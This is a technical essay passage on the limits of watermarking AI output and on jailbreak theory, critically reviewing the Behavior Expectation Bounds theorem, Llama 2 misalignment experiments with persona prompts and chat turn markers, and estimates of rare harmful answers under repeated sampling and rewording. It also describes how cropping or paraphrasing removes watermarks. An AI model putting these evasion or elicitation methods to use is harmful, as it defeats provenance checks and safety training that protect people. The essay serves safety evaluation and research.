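Flipping half the bits can require replacing all the tokens. If the program assigns one random bit to each token, an unrelated replacement has the same bit half the time, so replacing 60% of the tokens flips only about 30% of the bits. But a paraphraser merges sentences, adds words and moves phrases around rather than replacing tokens one by one at random, and a rewrite of a whole essay can easily exceed the limits in every row of the table.

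The basic guarantees also assume that the attacker cannot run the detector. In *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026) point out that someone with a general detection key could keep editing a text until the watermark disappears. They propose keys that work only for outputs on certain subjects. For example, a conference could give each area chair a key for submissions in that chair's field. This limits the damage if a key leaks, but a chair could still misuse the key within the field. They also cite newer schemes designed to withstand attackers who have access to a detector or a public detection key.

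### The coding limit

In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) asked how many symbols an attacker can change before no watermark can survive. Three of them had also worked on the removal theorem.

They reduce a watermark to what they call a zero-bit tamper-detection code. It has a secret key, a procedure that produces a codeword, and a decoder that labels any string "valid", "tampered" or "invalid". Two requirements matter for the limit:

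- Soundness: for any fixed string, the decoder answers "invalid" under almost every key.
- Tamper detection: if an attacker alters a codeword in a permitted way, the decoder almost always answers "tampered".

Any sound and robust watermark for fixed-length outputs provides such a code. The codeword is the watermarked model's answer to a fixed prompt, and the decoder runs the watermark detector. The decoder outputs "tampered" if the detector finds a watermark and "invalid" otherwise. It never outputs "valid", but the proof does not need that label.

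Now suppose the attacker replaces every symbol with a random one from an alphabet of q symbols. Each new symbol happens to equal the old one with probability 1/q, so the expected share of changed symbols is

1 − 1/q

The result is a completely random string, independent of the codeword. Soundness requires the decoder to almost always output "invalid" for this string, while tamper detection requires it to output "tampered". It cannot do both, so no scheme can be sound and also withstand every attack that changes symbols independently at a rate slightly above 1 − 1/q, which is one half for bits.

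The attack gives damaged codewords the same distribution as random strings, so the total variation distance between the two is zero and a detector's true positive rate cannot exceed its false positive rate. Francati and colleagues therefore find that loosening the soundness requirement hardly helps, since even a decoder that wrongly accepts half of all random strings misses about half of the damaged codewords.

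A matching construction shows that the limit is exact. The key is a random string that also serves as the codeword. The decoder counts the positions where a string differs from the key and answers "invalid" if the count is above a threshold just below n(1 − 1/q), where n is the length. With 10,000 bits and a threshold of 4,800, an unrelated string differs in 5,000 positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so it falls below the threshold about 3 times in 100,000. If an attacker flips each bit with probability 0.46, the codeword differs from the key in about 4,600 positions, and the decoder almost always detects the tampering. This is not a practical watermark, because the same codeword appears every time. For bits, Christ and Gunn's codes reach the same limit with codewords that look random.

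If every token of a text counts as a symbol, the critical rate for a vocabulary of 50,000 is 99.998%. The construction can come close to that only because its codewords are random sequences of tokens, which would be gibberish as text. A language model has far less freedom in choosing each token, so a watermark in real prose will fail well below that rate, though the theorem does not show how far below.

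### An image watermark near the limit

Francati and colleagues tested how an image watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song behaves near this limit. The image generator Stable Diffusion starts from an array of 16,384 random numbers, called a latent. The watermark sets the signs of these numbers according to a pseudorandom codeword. To check an image, the detector works backwards to estimate the latent. About 10% of the signs in this estimate are wrong even if nobody has edited the image.

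Most edits caused too few sign errors to remove the watermark. Noise, blur and colour changes never caused more than 26%, and strong JPEG compression, which visibly spoiled the image, caused 32%. But cutting 15 pixels from each side of a 512-pixel image and enlarging the rest to the original size brought the error rate close to 50%, with hardly any visible change. In more than a thousand trials, the decoder never recovered the codeword.

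Francati and colleagues acknowledge that cropping and resizing is a structured change, whereas the theorem assumes independent errors. The image they analyse in detail also retains some information about its codeword. Its error rate was 48.07%, while signs unrelated to the codeword would give 50% with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. A developer who had stored the codeword could therefore still have recognised the image. The parity checks alone are much less sensitive, because their signal almost vanishes as the error rate approaches 50%.

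Other tests suggest that the damage comes mainly from misalignment. Cropping the image and filling the border with black pixels caused only 16.7% errors, and shrinking the image and enlarging it again caused 12.1%. A detector that tried several crop sizes might therefore realign the image and recover the watermark. Francati and colleagues do not report testing such a detector, so we don't know whether a better detector could fix this scheme's weakness.

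### How the coding limit differs from the removal theorem

The attacker in the removal theorem needs a way to judge quality, because the edited text must be at least as good as the original. The theorem doesn't specify how many edits it takes to remove the watermark.

The attacker in the coding limit needs no judge, because her output doesn't have to be any good. Replacing every token of an essay with a random one removes the watermark, but it also destroys the essay. The coding limit caps the share of changed symbols that a designer can promise a watermark will survive, but it isn't a practical attack on text.

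### Watermarks in the meaning of an output

A designer can also put the watermark in the content, so that changes of wording or pixels don't affect it. Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, do this for images without access to the generator's internals. Their scheme is distortion-free, meaning the distribution of a single output, averaged over the possible keys, is exactly the original one. This is weaker than undetectability, because a user who sees many outputs made with one key might still notice a pattern. They report that Google DeepMind uses a distortion-free version of its SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini and that Anthropic has adopted a version of SynthID-Text for Claude.

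The scheme generates several candidate images for the same prompt. A neural network turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a hash sorts these lists into regions of similar content. The key assigns a secret score to every region, and the program chooses a candidate from a high-scoring region, correcting for regions that contain several candidates. Averaged over all keys, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen. The detector computes which region an image belongs to and looks up that region's score.

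Choosing among finished outputs limits how strong the signal can be. With N candidates, the chosen image can be one that the detector flags only if at least one of the N is. Each has a probability of FPR of being flagged, so

TPR ≤ N × FPR

With 32 candidates and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most 32% of single images. In the experiments, 32 candidates gave an AUROC of 0.920 for single images and 1.000 for groups of ten from the same source. For OpenAI's closed image model, eight candidates per image gave an AUROC of 0.978 for groups of five. Yossef and colleagues therefore recommend the method for cases such as a social media profile with many images. The provider has to generate N candidates for every image it delivers.

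The candidates must also differ in content. Yossef and colleagues define semantic entropy as −log of the probability that two independent outputs for the same prompt are closer than a chosen distance. If a prompt specifies a scene so fully that the outputs differ only in viewpoint, a robust representation puts them all in one region, leaving no distinct candidates to choose from.

This watermark withstands an adversary who has to preserve the content, such as someone who compresses, crops or filters an image before posting it. Edits can still remove the watermark if the network maps the edited content to a different region. Yossef and colleagues argue that even a deliberate attacker will struggle, because she cannot tell which parts of the content the prompt asked for and which the model chose freely.

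That argument applies to someone who finds an image and doesn't know the prompt. A student who wrote the prompt knows what she asked for and can change the rest. The removal theorem allows such changes, so it applies to semantic watermarks too.

### The legal standard in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the costs and the state of the art.

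The article does not specify an adversary, and the answer depends on which one a regulator has in mind. If the marking has to survive cropping and scattered changes, the results on pseudorandom codes suggest that this is feasible for long texts with enough entropy. Because marking requires entropy, providers also have a sound reason not to mark the wording of very short or fully determined answers, such as a date or the solution to an equation, though they could still attach a label to the file.

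The removal theorem is relevant if the watermark has to withstand a user who wrote the prompt and is willing to rewrite the whole answer. A provider who relies on the theorem would have to argue that such users have good enough judges and editing tools, which the experiments of Harel-Canada and colleagues put in doubt for the models of early 2025. The coding limit doesn't explain why a text watermark fails after light editing, because light editing changes far less than the limit of 50% of bits or 99.998% of tokens. For images, the cropping experiment is a reason to test ordinary edits directly, since a proof about independent errors does not cover them.

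## The theorem that unlikely behaviour can be prompted

Paraphrasing and editing change a text after the model has written it, whereas a jailbreak works beforehand, through the attacker's choice of the text that the model continues. Wolf and colleagues' framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds (BEB), treats this prompt as evidence about which component of the model is producing the text. They proved that, for a certain class of models, a few sentences can bring out a component that would produce fewer than one in ten million of the model's unprompted texts. The proof is short, and the most important question is whether real chat models belong to this class.

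### Scores and components

BEB deals with one behaviour at a time and gives every sentence s a score B(s) between −1 and +1. For politeness, an insult scores close to −1 and a courteous reply close to +1. The framework assumes that a correct score exists for every sentence. A model's expected score after a prompt is the average over the sentences it might write next:

B(prompt) = Σ P(s | prompt) × B(s)

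The score covers only the next sentence. Wolf and colleagues note that a guarantee about long answers would need scores for whole paragraphs, which would change the numbers below.

The framework then splits the model's text distribution into an ill-behaved and a well-behaved component:

P(text) = a × P_bad(text) + (1 − a) × P_good(text)

The equation applies to whole texts, as if one component were chosen at random before the first word, the ill-behaved one with probability a, and the entire text were then sampled from it. Wolf and colleagues justify the split by the training data, which comes from many sources, some more toxic than others. Sorting the sources into two groups gives two components.

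The weight a is fixed, but the prompt changes how much each component contributes to the next sentence. By Bayes' rule,

odds of the ill-behaved component after the prompt = a/(1 − a) × P_bad(prompt)/P_good(prompt)

A prompt that is fairly likely under the ill-behaved component and very unlikely under the well-behaved one therefore makes the next sentence more likely to be ill-behaved.

### Two conditions on the ill-behaved component

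The first condition is distinguishability. At every point in a text by the ill-behaved component, its distribution over next sentences must differ from the well-behaved component's by more than b nats of KL divergence, averaged over the texts it might have written so far. Each further sentence then adds evidence, on average, that the ill-behaved component is writing.

An April 2023 version by Wolf and colleagues required this difference after every prompt. The later version requires it only on average and allows it to shrink as the text gets longer, provided that the total evidence grows without limit. If the nth sentence adds only b/√n nats instead of b, a prompt that would have needed 7 sentences needs about 18. But if the ill-behaved component differs only in its opening sentence, the total evidence is limited, and so is the effect of any prompt.

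The second condition, persistence, requires the ill-behaved component's expected score to be at most γ, a negative number, after every possible prompt. A malicious character who becomes polite after a stern warning does not meet this condition. The proof uses the condition only for the one prompt it constructs, so a weaker version would be enough, but the component must at least keep behaving badly after long stretches of text like its own.

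### The theorem and its proof

If both conditions hold, then for any ε above zero there is a prompt of

(1/b) × (log 1/a + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences

that brings the model's expected score within ε of the ill-behaved component's, and so below γ + ε. The logarithms are natural.

Such a prompt can be found among the n-sentence texts that the ill-behaved component generates. The log-likelihood ratio between the two components is a sum with one term per sentence. Each term averages more than b over these texts, so the total averages more than nb. At least one of the texts must reach that average, and it can serve as the prompt.

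Now let w be the probability that the well-behaved component writes the next sentence. Bayes' rule gives

w ≤ (1 − a)/a × exp(−nb)

The model's expected score is a weighted average of the two components' scores, with weight w on the well-behaved one. Because all scores lie between −1 and +1, this average differs from the ill-behaved component's score by at most 2w. At the length in the theorem, exp(−nb) equals aε/4, so 2w is less than ε/2. The theorem's bound is only ε, so log 2 would have been enough instead of log 4.

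Suppose the ill-behaved component has a weight of one in a million and b is 5. If each sentence adds exactly 5 nats, it multiplies the odds by about 148:

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds, ill-behaved to well-behaved | Chance that the next sentence is from the ill-behaved component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.00015 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 0.022 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 4 | 485 | 99.8% |

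The change is abrupt, so a model that looks safe after two such sentences can fail after four. Making the component a thousand times rarer would delay the change by only 1.4 sentences.

### How long the prompt has to be

Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Llama models that log 1/a lies between 18 and 30, and b between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the other two logarithms add up to 3.7, and the bound is as follows:

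| log 1/a | Weight a | b | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 in 66 million | 20 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 1 in 11 trillion | 20 | 1.7 |
| 18 | 1 in 66 million | 5 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 1 in 11 trillion | 5 | 6.7 |

The guaranteed prompts are two to seven sentences long, rounded up to whole sentences. The second and third rows show that a much rarer component can need a shorter prompt if it is easier to distinguish. In 2023, Wolf and colleagues used this idea to explain jailbreaks in which the model plays a character. They argued that asking for a badly behaved persona can be more efficient than trying to evoke the bad behaviour directly.

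The theorem guarantees only that at least one prompt works, but a companion result covers most prompts drawn from the ill-behaved component. It assumes that the variance of the log-likelihood ratio grows by less than σ² per sentence. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the prompts then work once their length exceeds both twice the bound above and 4σ²/(b²δ). Wolf and colleagues estimate σ/b at between 0.35 and 1, which puts the second threshold at about 5 to 40 sentences if nine prompts in ten are to work.

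An outsider cannot sample from the ill-behaved component, so neither result gives the cost of finding a prompt without it.

### Preset instructions, conversations and selected answers

Many developers place instructions of their own before the user's text. BEB models these as text from the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to outweigh them. If the instructions are L sentences long, the attacker's prompt grows by

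(b′/b) × L + (σ/b) × √(L/δ) + 1 sentences

where b′ is an upper limit on the average evidence that each of these sentences gives for the well-behaved component. With the values that Wolf and colleagues estimate for one behaviour (b = 20, b′ = 30 and σ² = 50), ten sentences of instructions add about 20 sentences to the prompt, for a 90% guarantee. The result needs further assumptions, including that an ill-behaved sentence is always more likely under the ill-behaved component, whatever came before it.

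In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the text. A refusal is typical of the well-behaved component and strengthens it, so an attacker who begins with a bare request and is refused has a harder task. With the same values and log 1/a = 18, an attacker who receives five refusals of two sentences each needs about 39 sentences in total, compared with two in a single prompt. The 2023 version by Wolf and colleagues included the reverse result, that a misaligned model stays misaligned until the well-behaved text in the conversation is roughly as long as the prompt that misaligned it.

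A developer can also generate n answers and have a scoring program choose the best, which is called best-of-n sampling. If even one answer came from the well-behaved component, the program would choose it, so the attacker needs all n to come from the other component. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the prompt needs only (log n)/b more sentences to achieve this, or about 1.4 for a thousand answers at b = 5.

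This proof has a gap. The winning answer is the best of n samples from the ill-behaved component, but the proof treats it as an ordinary sample. Suppose that component writes a harmful answer (−1) 90% of the time and a harmless one (+1) otherwise, so its expected score is −0.8. If all 50 answers come from it, at least one will still be harmless with 99.5% probability, and an accurate scorer would choose a harmless one. The expected score is then 0.99, however long the prompt is. The result holds if the ill-behaved component never writes a harmless answer, and a scorer that makes mistakes would also help the attacker.

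### The experiment with Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They worked mainly with the chat version of Llama 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. The unmodified chat model served as the well-behaved component. For the ill-behaved component, they fine-tuned a copy on statements that express an undesired attitude, taken from a dataset by Ethan Perez and others.

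The experiments covered two behaviours, agreeableness and anti-immigration views. For agreeableness, the KL divergence between the stand-ins stayed above about 20 nats as the prompts grew longer, which gave the value b = 20. For anti-immigration views, b was about half as large.

The next experiment tested whether such prompts misalign the chat model. Wolf and colleagues had a fine-tuned model write ten prompts of at least ten sentences each. They gave the chat model the first sentence of each prompt, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 32 responses each time. They classified every response by hand, using only its first sentence.

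After one sentence of prompting, all responses were acceptable. As the prompts grew longer, more responses showed the undesired behaviour while others avoided it, as expected from a mixture of two components. For agreeableness, a line fitted to the KL divergence over the first three sentences predicted that the change would come after about three sentences, which was close to where it happened. Adding Llama's default instructions delayed the change by about one sentence.

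The two experiments used different formats, though. The first separated the statements with line breaks, and the chat model stayed well-behaved on these prompts, which is why it could serve as the well-behaved component. The second separated them with the markers that open and close a user's turn in Llama's chat format, and these prompts did misalign the same model.

### What the experiment measures

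A bound that holds for any mixture provides a check on the estimates. The model assigns every text at least *a* times the probability that the ill-behaved component assigns it, so the log-likelihood ratio of the ill-behaved component to the whole model cannot exceed log(1/*a*), however long the text.

In the line-break experiment, the fine-tuned model differed from the chat model by at least 20 nats per sentence. Over ten sentences, that would add up to at least 200 nats. If the fine-tuned model were a component of the chat model, its weight could be at most e^−200, or about 10^−87, which is far below the estimates of a.

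The experiment with turn markers has a similar problem. Wolf and colleagues take the KL divergence for the first sentence as log 1/a, and their fitted line falls to zero over three sentences. The divergences for the first three sentences are then log 1/a, two thirds of log 1/a and one third of log 1/a, which add up to 2 log 1/a. A mixture allows at most log 1/a in total, so the fitted a cannot be the fine-tuned model's true weight in the chat model.

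Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-in is not a true component and that the fitted values are approximate. The experiment is good evidence that a few sentences of a certain kind of text could misalign this model, but weak evidence for the parameter ranges and so for the bound of two to seven sentences. It also concerns attitudes expressed in one sentence, which are easier to elicit than, for example, a long and correct set of dangerous instructions.

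To support the mixture further, Wolf and colleagues examined how two Llama models represent text internally. A simple classifier could use these representations to tell desired from undesired statements, with an average accuracy of about 95% over 100 behaviours. They use this separation to derive a split of the model's probabilities into a good and a bad part. The theorem needs the bad part to have one fixed weight for texts of every length, but the derivation covers only a single next token and lets that weight change with the context in any way.

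### Why a nonzero probability is not enough

In the 2023 version of their paper, Wolf and colleagues summarised the theorem informally by saying that if a model has any chance of showing a negative behaviour, some prompt makes it do so "with probability 1". This claim is false unless it is restricted to "the limits of this framework", as it is in the abstract of the version they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

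Consider a model that ignores everything before the current sentence and writes an insult one time in a thousand. Insults have a nonzero probability, but no prompt can raise it. The model also has no persistent ill-behaved component. A component that always writes insults would produce n of them in a row with certainty, while the model does so with probability 0.001^n. The component's weight a therefore cannot exceed 0.001^n for any n, so it must be zero.

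In general, the largest weight a component can have is the smallest value of P(text)/P_bad(text) over all texts. A behaviour meets the theorem's conditions only if the model can sustain it over a long text without the probability falling much further at each step, so occasional lapses do not qualify.

If the memoryless model's texts are at most 100 sentences long, the always-insulting component has weight 10^−300. This is positive, so the theorem formally applies, with b at about 6.9. But the prompt it guarantees is 100.5 sentences long, which exceeds the 100-sentence limit.

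Many models may lie between these extremes. Suppose an ill-behaved character has a 5% chance of reverting to normal at each sentence. Over a long text, the chance that the character never reverts shrinks towards zero, so the theorem does not apply. But a suitable prompt could still make the next sentence ill-behaved about 95% of the time, so a model can be easy to jailbreak even if the theorem does not cover it.

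Where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that some prompt can make the model behave about as badly as its ill-behaved component, which may still produce some good sentences. If that component's expected score is −0.2 and every sentence scores either −1 or +1, then 60% of its sentences are bad. The theorem then guarantees a prompt that brings the model's share of bad sentences close to 60%, but it doesn't guarantee one that raises the share further.

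It is easy to mistake the theorem for the stronger claim. In the comments on the post *Jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment*, one commenter cited it as proof that a prompt can raise the probability of any possible behaviour arbitrarily close to 1, but retracted this after rereading the paper. Another objected that the existence of harmful inputs does not make defence infeasible. A password is also an input that opens a system, and the system is secure if finding the password takes too much effort.

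The same discussion lists jailbreaks that do not seem to depend on a change of character. Some give the model a false story in which a harmful answer would be justified, and others use machine-generated strings that look like gibberish. BEB could describe either kind as a prompt with a high likelihood ratio, but a malicious character would be unlikely to write gibberish. The proof builds prompts only from the ill-behaved component's typical text, so it does not explain why the gibberish strings work.

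### Chat formats and finite context

The theorem treats the prompt as text that the model could have written itself. In a chat, markers separate the user's words from the model's, which affects how much evidence the prompt gives about which component is answering. A rude message is little evidence, because a well-behaved assistant also receives rude messages. If both components assign the same probabilities to the user's messages, those messages do not change the odds between the components. Only the model's replies do, and while the model behaves well, they raise the odds of the well-behaved component.

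This may be why the format mattered so much in the Llama experiment. Turn markers inside the prompt could lead the chat model to process some of the undesired statements as its own earlier answers. A service could block this format by removing such markers from users' messages, though a user might still imitate a dialogue in ordinary words.

Training can also weaken persistence. If a developer trains a model to break off a harmful answer and refuse, long uninterrupted harmful text becomes less likely, and the largest possible value of the weight a falls with every sentence. Ordinary refusal training may change only how an answer begins. If so, it makes the ill-behaved component rarer but no less persistent, and the theorem still applies.

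A model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, limits prompt length. Wolf and colleagues suggest that such limits could in theory protect a well-aligned model, but the protection is slight for a fixed ill-behaved component. At b = 5, the prompt the theorem guarantees would exceed a window of 1,000 sentences only if a were below about 10^−2,170. A commenter on *Jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment* adds that context windows are growing far faster than the shortest jailbreaks.

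The theorem covers a model with fixed weights whose behaviour depends only on the text it receives, not a system that filters prompts or changes the model's internal state while it writes. Wolf and colleagues recommend research on such internal changes, known as representation engineering, but note that their effect on a model's usefulness is unknown. The commenter who retracted the strong claim points to a later example, *The Assistant Axis* by Christina Lu and others, which aims to stabilise a model's default character. The commenter suggests that adding monitoring and feedback in this way might break the theorem's assumptions.

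### Whether safety training makes jailbreaks easier

Developers often train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. In BEB, this training should lower a, and so lengthen the prompt that the theorem guarantees. If the training also makes the remaining bad behaviour more distinct, b rises, which shortens the prompt.

Either effect could be larger. If RLHF lowers a from one in a hundred to one in 66 million and raises b from 1.5 to 7.5, the bound at ε = 0.1 falls from 5.5 sentences to 2.9, even though the behaviour has become far rarer without a prompt. If b rises only to 3, the bound rises to 7.2 sentences.

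In April 2023, Wolf and colleagues listed "RLHF can make things worse" among their results. They had proved that a larger b shortens the prompt that the theorem guarantees, but whether RLHF raises b is an empirical question. The later version of their paper leaves the claim about RLHF as an open conjecture.

The evidence so far is a comparison of Llama 2 13B before and after chat training. The estimate of b was about five times higher for the chat model on both behaviours, as the conjecture predicts. However, these estimates come from the same kind of fitted line as before, and the model without chat training was easier to misalign at first. It produced undesired responses after a single sentence, when the chat model still produced none.

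Wolf and colleagues also suggest that the conjecture may explain why Perez and others found in 2022 that some undesired behaviours increased with more RLHF. Another possible explanation is that RLHF accidentally rewarded those behaviours, which would raise *a* instead of *b*. Testing the conjecture would require comparing the shortest misaligning prompts for many models before and after RLHF, because an estimate of *b* alone leaves out the change in *a*.

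## Whether the prompt can be found: search cost and rare behaviour

The mixture theorem proves that a prompt producing the unwanted behaviour exists, but an attacker still has to find it. She could instead repeat an ordinary request until the model happens to misbehave. These are three separate claims: that the prompt exists, that someone can find it, and that the behaviour appears after enough attempts. They imply vastly different amounts of work for the attacker.

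### Sampling, existence and search

Suppose each answer to a request shows some bad behaviour with probability p, independently of the other answers. A tester needs about ln(1/η)/p answers to see the behaviour at least once with probability 1 − η. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives this formula for testers looking for a rare trigger. If p is one in a million, a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour requires about 3 million answers. A service that receives a million such requests a day would produce one bad answer a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days.

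The mixture theorem's prompt is short by comparison. If the ill-behaved component has a weight of one in a million, each sentence adds 5 nats of evidence and ε is 0.1, the theorem guarantees a prompt of 3.5 sentences. Making both probabilities a thousand times smaller raises the number of answers that must be sampled to 3 billion, but lengthens the prompt by only 1.4 sentences.

A short prompt can still be hard to find. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^376 possible prompts of four 20-token sentences. How long a search takes depends on how many of them work and whether failed attempts help narrow the search. The theorem covers neither, because its proof takes the prompt from the ill-behaved component's text. Someone who can only sample from the whole model would need a million texts on average to get one from that component, and would then have to recognise it. The short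 prompt therefore saves effort only for an attacker who has another source of ill-behaved text, such as the fine-tuned model in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

The sampling probability p is the chance that one answer to a given request shows the behaviour, while the weight a is the share of unprompted texts that come from a component that keeps behaving badly. For the memoryless model that writes an insult one time in a thousand, p is 0.001 but a is zero. Conversely, a component with a tiny a can dominate the answers to a request that strongly favours it. If its weight after the request is w, and it shows the behaviour in a share r of its answers, then p is at least w × r. An evaluator who measures p cannot infer a from it, because the well-behaved component may also sometimes show the behaviour.

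### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often plain repetition is enough. They gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models and sampled 10,000 answers to each. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer:

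| Model | One answer, always using the likeliest token | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had done so for more requests.

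Counting requests with at least one harmful answer makes the result sensitive to the judge's mistakes, which Angell and colleagues acknowledge as a source of error. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved. The Olmo-3-7B result suggests that this judge made fewer such errors, because an error rate above about one in 50,000, if equal for every request, would have produced more than the observed 17.9%. Errors at that rate could explain only a small part of the result for Llama-3.1-8B.

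### Cheaper estimates and the effect of wording

Developers can estimate the probability of a rare harmful answer without drawing millions of samples. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. A harmful answer that is a thousand times more likely under the copy counts as a thousandth of an answer. The estimate is correct on average if the copy can produce every answer that the original can.

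The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. However, if the copy rarely writes some kind of harmful answer that the original does write, a small sample will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which ordinary users of a chat service do not have. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model rather than an altered copy, and repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

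Angell and colleagues also had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around any safeguard. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one printed example, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 in 10 million for the original wording and 28% for the most harmful rewording. Reaching a 95% chance of a harmful answer would take about 23 million samples with the original wording, but only ten with that rewording. Sampling ten answers to each of the 25 rewordings takes 250 samples, so in this case searching over rewordings requires about 90,000 times fewer samples than repeating the original request.

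The example is extreme, and its smallest probability is uncertain. The 10,000 direct samples can check estimates down to about one in 10,000, so any much lower estimate relies on importance sampling alone. Direct sampling confirmed that the most harmful rewordings produced harmful answers sooner.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

If wording matters this much, a small test will probably miss the worst query that users eventually send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad that query will be. They call the probability that a given query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, and convert each one into a score:

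score = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. Under the fitted line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor.

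Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% of at least one in 10,000. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor again gives the forecasts in the last three rows:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
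| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries requesting information about each of ten dangerous chemical and nine biological topics. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They mostly measured how bad a query was by the probability that the model would give one fixed harmful answer, which they could compute without sampling answers.

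The table compares their average errors, in orders of magnitude, with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores:

| Quantity | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer overall, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

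An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is usually informative but occasionally very wrong. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

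In a smaller test that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicates useful instructions. The forecasts' average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or 17 percentage points. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

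Angell and colleagues criticise relying on one fixed answer, since a model can give the same information in many ways. They used their own estimates instead, and used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%. Their forecasts were reliable, but the test was easy because the larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both.

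The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues point out that real adversaries may adapt to the model, and someone who optimises a prompt no longer draws from that distribution. Evaluators can run an optimised search themselves, but it may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss others because it covers the wrong prompts. It is also risky to extrapolate a related quantity, success over repeated attempts, from few attempts to many. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) found that it follows no fixed power law, based on tests with small open models and automated judges.

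### Why safety training leaves harmful answers possible

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, offer a statistical explanation for these rare answers. They divide a prompt into a concept (the information it asks for) and a query (the wording around it). For each harmful concept, the model has a finite set of possible answers, some harmful and some safe. A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the harmful answers together have a probability of at least p, so an attacker needs at most 1/p attempts on average to get a harmful answer. The attacker can change only the query, and this moves the model's distribution over answers by at most a distance ε.

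Their theorem puts the chance that such an attacker succeeds at no less than

1 − γ × V

V is approximately the share of all possible answer distributions that are safe and too far from the harmful ones for the attacker to move the model from one to the other. γ is the highest concentration of trained models anywhere in that safe region, relative to models with randomly chosen distributions.

V is usually tiny. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers, 300 of them harmful, and p is 10%. If someone chose a distribution over these answers uniformly at random, the harmful ones would nearly always have a total probability of around 30%. Fewer than one distribution in 10^60 would give them less than 10%, so a model chosen this way would almost certainly be unsafe, even without an attacker.

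But developers do not pick models at random. If training always produced a model in the safe region, γ would have to be at least 1/V, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Su and colleagues state that the theorem applies only if training does not concentrate models in an extremely safe area, although its title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", omits this condition.

The proof that prevention fails assumes that safety training does not eliminate the harmful answers a model learned from its original data. If every prompt gave these answers zero probability, rewording a prompt could not produce them. Su and colleagues attribute their survival to the penalty in RLHF for moving too far from the earlier model. Under the standard penalty, the optimal model multiplies each answer's earlier probability by a factor that depends on its reward, which can make a harmful answer extremely rare but never impossible.

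A behaviour can remain possible but be too rare to find by sampling, for example if its probability is 10^−30. The practical risk depends on how far rewording the prompt can raise that probability. The theorem takes this as given in ε and does not cover how hard it is to find the right wording.

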